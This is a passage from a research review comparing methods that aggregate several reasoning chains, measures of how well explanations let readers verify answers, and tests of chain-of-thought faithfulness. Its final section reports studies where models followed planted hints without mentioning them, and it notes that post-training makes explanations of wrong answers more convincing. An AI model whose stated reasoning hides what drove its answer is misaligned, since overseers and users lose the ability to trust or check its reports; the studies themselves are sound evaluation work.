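Wu and colleagues make the strongest claim about learning from failed attempts. They tested TTT-Consolidate, which briefly trains an adapter on the chains before answering. The test used 1,645 questions from ten mathematics and science benchmarks. For each question they collected 40 chains from five models and picked eight. In one condition all eight were wrong, and in another at most three were right. The table shows average accuracy over the ten benchmarks. The third column shows results for the best aggregator that reads the chains in its prompt, an untrained model with its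 reasoning mode on. The last column shows results for the same base model working alone with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Model and chains | Vote | Best prompt-based aggregator | TTT-Consolidate | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, none right | 0.0 | 13.0 | 23.6 | 28.5 |
| 1.7B, up to three right | 22.7 | 25.8 | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| 4B, none right | 0.0 | 19.6 | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| 4B, up to three right | 22.7 | 34.9 | 57.6 | 46.7 |

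Voting's score of zero is not a useful comparison, because the experiment used only wrong chains in this condition and any method that picks among existing answers would also score zero. Voting scores low in the other condition for a similar reason.

The selection also doesn't make the questions hard. Every question appears in both conditions, including easy ones, and about half of the all-wrong chains come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the weakest of the five models. A competent model should therefore be able to solve many of the questions whatever the chains contain. The last column confirms this, since TTT-Consolidate with all-wrong chains did worse on average than its own base model reasoning alone. It did better than the base model when some of the chains could be right, but in that condition it could also have adopted a right answer from the chains.

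TTT-Consolidate writes a shorter answer than the model alone, which puts it at some disadvantage in that comparison. A closer comparison is with a model that Wu and colleagues trained on the same teacher solutions and asked to answer briefly without any chains. On four of the mathematics benchmarks, the 1.7B version of this model averaged 3.0%, while TTT-Consolidate given only wrong chains averaged 21.3%. For the 4B models, the averages were 7.9% and 39.7%. The failed chains may therefore partly substitute for long reasoning.

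Further controls altered what the adapter trained on, again with all-wrong chains:

| What the adapter trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 |
| Eight copies of the question | 5.4 |
| Chains from other problems | 4.0 |
| One chain in each of eight adapters, then a vote | 11.7 |
| All eight chains in one adapter | 22.0 |

This is good evidence that the question's own chains matter. If TTT-Consolidate were only solving each problem afresh, chains from other problems should have done about as well. The gap between 11.7% and 22.0% also suggests that it helps to train on the chains together, but the separate adapters may have done badly for other reasons. The total amount of training was the same in both cases, so each of the eight adapters got about an eighth of it and may have been undertrained. Their starting weights had also come from training on groups of chains, so they may have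 been used outside the conditions they were prepared for.

Adding more wrong chains also raised accuracy on three benchmarks, from 15.2% with two chains to 23.6% with eight and 26.5% with sixteen, while the prompt-based aggregators stayed below 7%. The amount of training again increased with the number of chains.

A wrong chain can be useful even if it contains no good step, because it can show which answer to rule out. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so eight wrong chains can help with elimination. When all the chains were wrong, TTT-Consolidate scored 22.7% on this benchmark, below the 25% expected from guessing. A version with reinforcement learning in its outer loop reached 40.0%, but elimination could explain that score, since guessing between two options would be right half the time if the chains had covered the other two. Elimination can't explain much of the success on mathematics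 problems with open answers, but the reinforcement-learning version did better on only two of the four mathematics benchmarks that Wu and colleagues list separately.

Three leading language models also compared 100 TTT-Consolidate solutions with the chains the aggregator had been given, all of which were wrong. The judges labelled 98 of the solutions as synthesis, but the other label was for copying one chain verbatim, so a solution produced without using the chains could also count as synthesis. In a separate sample of 100, where some chains could be right, the judges found one copy. These results make verbatim copying unlikely, but they don't show whether the aggregator combined the chains or solved the problem afresh.

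### Changing the stated answers

Another way to test whether an aggregator counts answers is to change the answers and keep the reasoning the same. Wu and colleagues took sets in which four to seven of the eight chains were right and swapped the right and wrong final answers. Most chains now ended in a wrong answer, although their reasoning still led to the right one. An aggregator that counts final answers should fail, while one that follows the reasoning should be mostly unaffected.

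Before the swap, the prompt-based aggregators scored 80–90% on several benchmarks. After it, the one trained with reinforcement learning lost up to 64 points and the untrained one up to 52, while TTT-Consolidate lost between 5 and 17. The large drops are convincing evidence that the prompt-based aggregators relied heavily on the stated answers. If they had worked through the chains or solved the questions themselves, swapping the last line should have lowered their scores much less.

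TTT-Consolidate's small drops are harder to interpret. The altered chains contradict themselves. For example, a chain might calculate that 3 + 6 = 9 and then give 27 as the answer. Natural mistakes usually come with reasoning that supports them, so resistance to these swaps doesn't show that a method could resist an ordinary wrong majority. Most chains also still contain the right result in their working, so an aggregator could count those results instead of the final lines and never combine two chains. A model that ignored the chains would have no drop.

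TTT-Consolidate's design also makes small drops likely. A swap changes only the few tokens of the final answer, out of several hundred in a typical chain, so it has little effect on the adapter's training.

Farmanfarmaian made the opposite change, removing the reasoning so that the model saw only the four answers. When at least two of the answers were right, the full solutions at first seemed to add 16.1 points over the bare answers. But the scoring program had taken the first answer in each response, which could be one that the model was only quoting from a solution. With new responses, scored by their last answer, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points. The aggregator may therefore have gained almost nothing from the reasoning in these sets.

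A finer test used sets where every solution was wrong and put each solution's answer in a separate field. Replacing that answer with a different wrong one made the model 6.8 percentage points more likely to give the new answer, so the stated answer steers the model somewhat. Hiding the answer didn't improve accuracy, but the answer could still appear earlier in the reasoning, so this doesn't rule out a larger influence.

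### When the aggregator departs from the majority

AggLM can't just be counting votes, because it outperforms majority voting. Its advantage was largest when few of the eight solutions shared the most common answer, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that careful reasoning matters most when the right answer is in the minority.

The breakdown by majority size fits that account, but it would look much the same if AggLM sometimes solved problems from scratch. Voting is weak when the solutions disagree widely, so a method with any other source of right answers can gain the most in those cases. When seven of eight solutions agree, the vote is usually right and no method can improve on it by much. The breakdown also doesn't separate sets with a right minority answer from sets with no right answer, and only in the second kind would a right final answer show that AggLM hadn't selected it from the set.

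Other results make it unlikely that AggLM mostly solves problems from scratch. On AIME 2025 it scored about 14 points higher than a single new solution from the model it started from, with outputs less than a third as long. Its printed reasoning on the coin problem also shows selection: it compared one solution's count of 390 failing amounts with another's count of 750 and chose the first. On the triangle problem, where every solution was wrong, it reached the right area and then wrote that the other solutions disagreed. Zhao and colleagues present this as combining useful strategies from the solutions. AggLM could equally have solved the problem from scratch, and the printed text has gaps where the decisive steps may have been.

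*Compute as Teacher* (2025) uses merged answers as training targets. The merged answer differed from the majority vote on 5–7% of questions and was right in 82–86% of those cases, or about 4–6% of all questions. On about 1% of questions, it was right although every chain was wrong. So in most cases where the merged answer was right and the majority was wrong, some chain had already given the right answer. The paper attributes the remaining 1% to synthesis because selection could not have produced those answers, but the aggregator could also have solved those questions from scratch.

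### Choosing a chain instead of writing an answer

*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared an aggregator that writes a new answer with one that must pick an existing attempt, on long tasks such as searching the web and writing research reports. Writing a new answer was better overall. The difference was large on research reports, where different attempts had different good parts, and smaller on search tasks, where an attempt tends to be clearly right or clearly wrong.

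*When Agents Disagree* (2026) found instead that picking the best candidate beat merging them by 3.86 standard deviations, a very large effect. Its explanation is that merging blends good and bad candidates into a compromise. One Claude Sonnet model did the merging in a single pass, so the result may not apply to trained aggregators or to merging over several rounds.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of combining chains. A model that writes a new answer can do new reasoning, while a model that picks must return an existing answer even if it works out a different one. Writing could therefore score higher because of the extra attempt, so these comparisons also need the control without chains.

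### Shuffling and removing steps

If an aggregator favoured the first chain in its prompt, changing the order should change its accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested Universal Self-Consistency, which picks the most consistent response, with the chains in five random orders. Accuracy averaged 89.7% on GSM8K and 37.3% on MATH, a harder set of problems, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2 points. Such small variation makes a strong preference for one position unlikely. It isn't evidence that the model follows the reasoning, because counting the answers would also give the same result in any order.

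*Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) tested methods that pick one of several chains by the probabilities a model assigns to them. Shuffling a chain's sentences did not consistently make the choice worse. On mathematics problems, rewording the chains lowered accuracy by 0.2% at most, and cutting off the later steps also made little difference. These methods can apparently choose well without a complete or properly ordered argument. An aggregator that writes its own solution might depend more on the order, but *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that. It found that models could still extract the answer from a single chain with its lines shuffled.

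To show that a model combined chains, an experiment has to remove a step that the answer needs. Farmanfarmaian did this with an artificial task whose answer was the sum of two values, each appearing in a different wrong solution. The model was right 76.7% of the time when it read the solutions, and never right when it saw only their final answers or no solutions at all. It must have taken a value from each solution, since neither counting answers nor solving the problem from scratch could succeed. Even a small untrained model can therefore combine chains when the parts are easy to find and only need to be added. On the competition problems, where the useful parts were not laid out this way, the same model did worse with four wrong solutions than with none.

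## Scores given to explanations by authors and by model judges

Even when an aggregator combines steps correctly, its explanation may not help anyone judge the answer. A simple way to assess explanations is to score them. Yoran and colleagues scored MCR's explanations themselves and concluded that people can use them to verify its answers. Others have had language models score explanations. Most of these scores depend on whether an explanation is relevant, well argued or clearly written, and an explanation for a wrong answer can be all three.

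### Ratings by four of MCR's authors

Four graduate students on Yoran and colleagues' team read 600 MCR explanations, 100 from each dataset except FEVEROUS. They scored each explanation from 1 (irrelevant or incorrect) to 3 (correct and containing all the relevant information). They gave 82% of the explanations a 3 and fewer than 3% a 1.

The raters also answered each question using only the explanation. The team counted these answers only for explanations with a score of 3, since the others might leave out something essential. They report that the raters' answers matched MCR's in 90% of cases, although the average across the six datasets in their appendix is 92%. The last two columns of the table compare the raters' answers and MCR's answers with those in the datasets.

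| Dataset | Explanations scored 3 | Reader agreement | Raters' accuracy | MCR's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 79% | 89.9 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| Fermi | 60% | 76.0 | 47.8 | 40.7 |
| QuaRTz | 91% | 98.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | 77% | 95.4 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| 2WikiMQA | 97% | 94.9 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Bamboogle | 90% | 98.2 | 71.5 | 71.4 |

The raters had helped to develop the method and had an interest in its success. They didn't score the individual chains in the same way, so the 82% isn't evidence that a combined explanation is better than the chains behind it. It is unclear whether they could see MCR's answers. The appendix describes a rater who has the question and the explanation, but the printed instructions also mention the final answers. Seeing the answers would have made it easier to agree.

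### Agreement on wrong answers

The larger problem with measuring reader agreement is that a misled reader counts as a success. On HotpotQA, the raters' answers matched MCR's 95.4% of the time, but both had an F1 score of only 49.2 against the dataset's answers. Fewer than half of MCR's answers may have been wrong, because some of the dataset's answers are themselves wrong or outdated and F1 penalizes differences in wording, but the raters repeated nearly all of MCR's mistakes.

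StrategyQA and QuaRTz allow an exact count of the wrong MCR answers that raters repeated, because their questions have two possible answers. Of the 79 StrategyQA explanations with a score of 3, MCR was right on 57 and the rater on 61, and the two differed on 8. One of them must be right whenever they differ, so the rater was right on 6 of the 8 and MCR on 2. The raters therefore repeated 16 of MCR's 22 wrong answers. On QuaRTz, they repeated 11 of 12, which brings the total to 27 of 34, or about 79%.

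This calculation assumes that nobody answered "Unknown". The raters were supposed to rely on the explanation and not look for mistakes in it, so readers who tried to check the answers might find more mistakes. But the experiment gives no evidence that they would, and the figures are evidence against the claim that these explanations let people verify MCR's answers.

The relevance scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones either. Across the six datasets, MCR's accuracy averages 64.9% on questions whose explanations received the top score of 3, and 64.3% on all questions in the main experiment.

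### What caused MCR's errors

Yoran and colleagues also read 700 of MCR's errors, 100 per dataset, and recorded their causes. The table averages the results separately for questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated (StrategyQA, Fermi and QuaRTz) and questions that state them (the other four datasets). An error can have more than one cause, so the columns add up to slightly more than 100%.

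| Cause | Steps unstated | Steps set out |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was acceptable or the question ambiguous | 13% | 26% |
| No chain contained the necessary steps | 23% | 13% |
| The search found nothing relevant and the model made up a fact | 14% | 31% |
| The chains contradicted one another | 13% | 18% |
| The chains contained a correct explanation, but MCR wrote a wrong one | 16% | 13% |
| The explanation was correct, but the answer wasn't | 27% | 4% |

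The errors in the last row are the easiest for a reader to catch, because a correct explanation leads to the right answer. They are common only where the question leaves the steps unstated. Yoran and colleagues attribute 66% of errors on the other questions, excluding acceptable answers, to failed searches and contradictions. A made-up fact looks like any other statement in the explanation. When the chains disagree, the explanation may give only one version, as it did for Ben-Yehuda's father. The reader would need the search results or the other chains to notice either problem.

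On QuaRTz, 40% of the errors came with a correct explanation, so the raters in the agreement test should have disagreed with about five of MCR's twelve wrong answers, but they disagreed with only one. Although the samples are small and separate, one would expect this result if the raters could see MCR's answers.

### A model judge for Reasoning Consensus

Parulekar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to judge the explanations from Reasoning Consensus. For each of 1,619 questions, the judge compared two explanations of the method's chosen answer: the best-supported subgraph and a randomly chosen subgraph leading to the same answer. It picked the better justification based on whether the facts came from the problem or followed from it, whether the inferences were valid, and whether there were gaps or irrelevant steps. It judged each pair in both orders, without being told which explanation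 was which or whether the answer was right.

The model judge preferred the best-supported subgraph 57% of the time. Because model judges tend to favour longer texts, Parulekar and colleagues also estimated the probability of this preference between explanations of equal length, which was 0.61 (interval 0.58 to 0.64). The preference was strongest on medical questions, at 0.69. On GPQA Diamond it was 0.56, with an interval that includes 0.5 (no preference).

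This is modest evidence that counting support for each step finds better arguments than choosing at random. The random subgraph is a weak baseline because it may depend on a claim that appears in only one chain. Comparing support counting with the best single chain, or with an explanation written by Mixture-of-Agents, would be a harder test.

The comparison also can't test whether people can verify an explanation, because both explanations always reach the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the judge can only prefer the more convincing argument for it. Showing that argument to a reader could make the error harder to catch.

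### Automatic scores for CRAFT

Ling and colleagues scored CRAFT's chains with ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures of written reasoning. They used four of them, which estimate:

- how closely the steps match the text of the problem;
- how grammatical the worst step is;
- how fluent the whole chain is;
- whether any step contradicts the problem.

CRAFT's chains scored higher than the same models' ordinary chains on all four measures, in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

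ROSCOE calls the first measure "faithfulness", but a chain can match the problem's text closely and still draw a false conclusion from it. The score also gives no information about what determined the model's answer.

CRAFT's chains may also score higher partly because they are short. The grammar score depends on the worst step, and the contradiction check looks for any bad step, so a longer chain has more chances to score badly. With GPT-5.4-nano on Omni-MATH, CRAFT's chains average 7.2 steps and ordinary ones 40.4. Even if steps in both kinds of chain were equally good, each with an independent 2% chance of looking bad, 87% of seven-step chains would have no bad step, compared with 45% of forty-step chains.

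Another experiment by Ling and colleagues shows that copying can raise the scores. They gave four models the correct answer and asked for the reasoning. On CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the ROSCOE scores of all four models improved. The researchers explain that the models repeated the correct option, which also appears in the text that ROSCOE compares these chains with. On GSM8K, giving the answer lowered the scores of all four models.

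The same models also had difficulty finding mistakes. On PRMBench, a collection of solutions with flawed or redundant steps, they classified 70–82% of individual steps correctly when they didn't have the answer, but located the first error in only 58–66% of cases. These models are small or inexpensive, and Opus 5.5 would probably do better, but a model judge can give a fluent verdict without having found the step that matters.

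### Balanced verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a score called balanced verifiability, $v_{\text{bal}}$, to measure verifiability directly. A rater, either a person or a language model, judges whether an answer is right. One judgement uses only the question and the answer, and another also uses the explanation.

Let $G = 1$ if the answer is right and $G = 0$ if it is wrong. Let $c_0 = 1$ if the judgement without the explanation is correct, and $c_j = 1$ if the judgement with it is correct. Each is 0 otherwise. The values of $G$ and $c_0$ divide the answers into four cells, and the measure takes the share of correct judgements with the explanation in each:

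$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{\text{FP}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=0,\, c_0=0] && \text{wrong answers accepted without the explanation},\\
v_{\text{TN}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=0,\, c_0=1] && \text{wrong answers rejected without it},\\
v_{\text{FN}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=1,\, c_0=0] && \text{right answers rejected without it},\\
v_{\text{TP}} &= \mathbb{E}[c_j \mid G=1,\, c_0=1] && \text{right answers accepted without it}.
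\end{aligned}
$$

Balanced verifiability is the plain average:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}).$$

In an invented case, a model gives 100 answers and 90 are right. One reader accepts any answer that comes with an explanation. Another reads critically, catches some errors and wrongly rejects some good answers. The table gives the number of correct judgements each reader makes.

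| Type of answer | Answers | Accepts everything | Reads critically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, accepted without the explanation | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong, rejected without it | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Right, rejected without it | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Right, accepted without it | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both readers are correct 90% of the time. But the reader who accepts everything has cell scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so $v_{\text{bal}}$ is 0.5. The critical reader's scores are 0.5, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.95, which average 0.75. An explanation that never changes anyone's judgement also gets 0.5, since its cell scores are 0, 1, 0 and 1. To score higher, an explanation must correct mistaken judgements without making too many correct ones wrong.

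With equal weights, four wrong answers in the example count as much as eighty right ones, so a few judgements can change the score a lot. The average also doesn't show whether a gain comes from catching errors or from accepting more right answers, so the four cells are worth reading separately.

### Nineteen students and three model raters

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition-style mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one, and never saw the same problem twice. They had up to four minutes per problem and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper.

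The students were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them, a gap of about four judgements out of 152 in each condition. Zhu and colleagues report no significance test, but the difference has a rough margin of error of nine percentage points either way, so the explanations may have helped a little, hurt a little or made no difference. The students were also unusually well prepared, having passed a test of checking model-written solutions, and they earned more money for more accurate judgements. The explanations came from single responses, so the study doesn't show whether combined ones would do better. Larger experiments with people provide stronger evidence on explanations in general.

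The study mainly aimed to test whether language models could stand in for human raters. Three small commercial models judged the same answers. Without an explanation or space to reason, they were correct only 55.0% of the time. A short space for reasoning raised this to 85.0%, and an explanation without that space raised it to 84.8%.

To compare the models with the students, Zhu and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the share of matching judgements $p_o$ for the share $p_e$ expected by chance:

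$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.481 for answers alone, when the models had space to reason, and 0.501 for answers with explanations. Zhu and colleagues call this high agreement. If both groups accept half the answers, so that $p_e = 0.5$, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on three out of four judgements.

Two raters who are usually right will agree often even if they make different mistakes. With explanations, the models were correct 84.8% of the time and the students 80.9%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 72% of judgements:

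$$0.848 \times 0.809 + 0.152 \times 0.191 \approx 0.715.$$

That corresponds to a kappa of 0.43, not far below the measured 0.501. For answers alone, the same calculation gives 0.47, almost exactly the measured value. The calculation is only approximate because it assumes that both groups err equally often on right and wrong answers. Still, it suggests the study gives little evidence that an explanation that fools a model will also fool a person. All of Zhu and colleagues' remaining results come from the three models.

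### More accurate models, more convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues then evaluated the explanations of seven models on five benchmarks. The table shows the results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which every model made many mistakes. The last two columns give the percentage of wrong answers that raters rejected after reading the explanation, split by how they judged the answer without it.

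| Model | Accuracy | $v_{\text{bal}}$ | Wrong answers accepted without explanation | Wrong answers rejected without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3 | 0.654 | 47.9 | 84.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.629 | 32.9 | 65.7 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8 | 0.648 | 32.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 | 0.639 | 42.6 | 56.8 |
| Grok-4 | 71.6 | 0.539 | 7.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1 | 0.590 | 16.6 | 35.3 |
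| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3 | 0.563 | 5.2 | 27.5 |

The more accurate models tend to have lower verifiability, and the difference comes from the wrong answers. When the model raters had rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3 without seeing its explanation, they accepted it 72.5% of the time after reading the explanation. The procedure may account for part of this, because the raters had space to reason when they judged the answer alone but had to reply at once when they also had the explanation.

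Accuracy itself may not be what lowers verifiability. A stronger model's remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions, where the raters know less. Very accurate models also leave few mistakes to judge. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 were right on about 98% of answers to MATH500, a set of competition problems, and Zhu and colleagues used only 200 questions from each benchmark. Half of each model's score therefore depends on answers marked wrong on very few questions, and some of those answers may be right. Llama4-Maverick, which was 90.3% accurate on MATH500, had the highest verifiability of the seven models there, at 0.833. None of the seven is a leading model in 2026.

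Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B through post-training, the stages that turn a basic text predictor into an assistant. Verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 from start to end in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, although they describe it as stagnant. Nearly all of this gain came from right answers, which the raters accepted more often. In all eight combinations, when raters had rejected a wrong answer without an explanation, they were less likely to keep rejecting it after reading the finished model's explanation than after reading the starting model's. Post-training therefore seems to make explanations more persuasive whether or not the answer is right.

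On this evidence, a developer can't assume that a more accurate model gives explanations that are easier to check, but the evidence doesn't establish a general trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar result from Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), who found no correlation between the two in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Through Reusability and Verifiability*. "Verifiability" may not mean quite the same thing in both papers.

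Choosing one of several responses can also raise accuracy without improving verifiability. When Zhu and colleagues had Llama3.1-8B choose from five responses to each MATH500 problem by estimating which was most likely to be right, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points but verifiability fell by 0.050. With Tulu3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 8.8 points and verifiability barely changed. None of the selection rules they tried consistently improved verifiability.

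### Writing disagreement into the explanation

Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, more formally, or more briefly, without changing their content. On GSM8K, every style lowered verifiability for every model, by 0.015 to 0.080. They also rewrote the model's least confident responses to sound uncertain, which usually raised verifiability by less than 0.02. Rewriting every response often worked best, so the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

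Their method for mathematics, reflect-and-rephrase, uses several samples instead. It has two steps:

1. A model compares the response with alternative responses to the same question and looks for steps where they differ or that may be wrong.
2. The model rewrites the explanation so that the doubtful steps are visible, but keeps the final answer.

In an invented example, a response to the cafeteria problem calculates that 23 − 20 = 13, adds 6 and answers 19. The alternative responses all answer 9. The rewritten explanation still ends in 19 but includes a warning that the subtraction may be wrong. A useful system would also correct the answer, but Zhu and colleagues keep the answer fixed so that any change in the raters' judgements comes from the explanation.

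The next table shows the change in $v_{\text{bal}}$ for three models' explanations. TruthfulQA asks questions that tend to bring out common misconceptions.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | +0.040 | +0.027 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | +0.024 | +0.048 | 0.000 | −0.069 |
| OLMo2-7B | +0.061 | +0.083 | +0.006 | −0.027 |

In mathematics, verifiability improved every time, mostly because the raters caught more errors. Making every explanation sound uncertain had helped very little, so the raters weren't just reacting to cautious wording. In one case, Llama3.1-8B on MATH500, the warnings also led the raters to reject more right answers, including five percentage points more of those they had doubted before reading the explanation.

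The instructions for the rewrite tell the model not to mention the alternatives, so a reader learns that a step is doubtful but not whether one alternative or all of them disagreed. Reasoning Consensus, by contrast, shows the rival steps with their counts but does not identify which is wrong. Nobody has tested whether readers do better with a warning, the counts or both.

### Factual questions need another source

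Reflect-and-rephrase did not consistently help on factual questions and could do harm on TruthfulQA. With Tulu3.1-8B, raters caught 42% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation before the rewrite, but only about 20% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a calculation can be checked for consistency, while a factual claim needs separate verification. Shared errors may also contribute. If every sample repeats the same misconception, as in the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, comparing the samples reveals no conflict, and the rewrite may sound more certain.

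For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used a method called oracle-rephrase. A small model lists the claims in an explanation, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The small model then adds a visible note after every claim not labelled correct. Verifiability rose for all three models, by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA.

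The "oracle" is another language model, with no search engine or reference work. It saw the question and the whole response, so it may often have known the right answer. A developer with access to such a model could ask it the question directly. Even with its notes, balanced verifiability reached only about 0.7. The scores come from model raters, and a person might ignore a correct note or trust a false one. Still, the experiment shows that adding information can help where rewording and comparing samples fail.

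MCR's errors suggest how this could apply to multi-hop questions. On questions that set out their steps, contradictions between chains contributed to 18% of errors. An aggregator could show these contradictions to the reader without consulting any other source. Failed searches contributed to 31% of errors. Comparing chains would reveal a made-up fact only if the chains made up different facts.

If MCR kept its search results instead of dropping them, it could mark any claim in the explanation that they don't support. In the worked example about *Polish-Russian War*, it could note that the search result doesn't name the director's mother. The name may still be right, but the reader would know which claim to look up. Such notes would not catch a search result that is wrong or about a different person with the same name, and Yoran and colleagues did not test them. Their variant that included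 the evidence in the meta-reasoner's input was less accurate on most datasets, so it may work better to leave that input unchanged and check the explanation against the evidence afterwards.

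## Tests of whether the explanation reflects how the answer was reached

A note beside an unsupported claim can help a reader check an answer, but it doesn't show whether the claim contributed to the answer. Reading the explanation more carefully can't settle this question of faithfulness, so researchers change something the model reads or has written and see how the rest of its output responds.

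*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information passes from the prompt to the chain and from the chain to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also affect the answer directly, in a way the chain doesn't record. Some tests therefore add information to the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. Others alter the chain and check whether the answer changes.

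### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' chains of thought contained arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

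In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar test of two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Its researchers added hints to the questions, some correct and some deliberately wrong. According to their summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude's chain mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and R1's did so in 39%. They add that the models didn't need a chain for these tasks. The figures may therefore be higher on problems that the model can solve only by writing out its steps.

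The percentage also depends on which cases count. *CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version of the test that uses only open-ended questions the model answers correctly without a hint, and only hints that suggest a wrong answer. Suppose there are 200 such questions, and adding the hints makes the model switch to the hinted answer on 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 chains acknowledge the hint's influence, the score is 15/50, or 30%. The other 150 questions don't count, so a model that rarely follows hints gets a score based on few cases.

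Models may also disclose some hints far more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single rate from a hint test therefore cannot represent a model's faithfulness in general.

Contradictions can reveal unfaithful reasoning even if nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary benchmark questions. For example, a model might answer "Yes" when asked whether A is larger than B, and "Yes" again when asked whether B is larger than A, giving a different argument each time. The paper concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful.

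### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that a chain of thought is unfaithful whenever it omits a hint that changed the answer. They tested three small models on multi-hop questions, including some from StrategyQA. The hint was either a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, the chain left it out at least 80% of the time. They argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't describe everything that influences a model.

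If so, sampling more chains should sometimes produce one that mentions the hint. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance of finding at least one mention among $k$ of them. If $n$ chains gave the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

With the professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$ for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the metadata and the black squares, extra samples made little difference.

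The figure of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. If every chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, sixteen independent chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time:

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A reader who saw one of those chains would usually learn nothing about the hint, though the result does show that the model can report this kind of influence. At the same rate, an aggregator reading five chains would see the hint mentioned about half the time, but the final explanation might still omit it. CRAFT cuts any link between steps that appears in only one of five chains, so it could easily remove the only sentence that disclosed the hint.

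Zaman and Srivastava also show that different tests give conflicting results. They took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so those chains had affected the answer even though they left out the hint.

### Cutting the chain short and adding mistakes

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced chains with dots in one of several tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They sampled 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, using a model with 175 billion parameters. The chains averaged only four sentences.

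In the truncation test, researchers cut a chain of thought after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after four, the last three probably had little effect on it. In the second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued the chain from there. If the answer changes, the model isn't ignoring the chain.

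The table gives results for four of the tasks. The last two columns summarize how much the answers changed, where 0 means they never did.

| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Truncation | Added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

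On ARC Easy, the model could answer nearly all the questions without a chain of thought, so the chains had little to add. More surprisingly, the chains on LogiQA barely improved accuracy but clearly affected the answers, so an explanation can influence an answer without making it better. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. This is probably because such models can answer more questions without the chain.

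*LIFT* (2025) uses a version of the truncation test that can detect smaller effects, because it measures the probability of the answer $a$ to question $q$. For step $i$ in a chain $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the score is

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

If cutting the chain before step 3 lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, then $s_3 = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. The score measures the combined effect of removing step 3 and everything after it, so it can't show which of those steps mattered.

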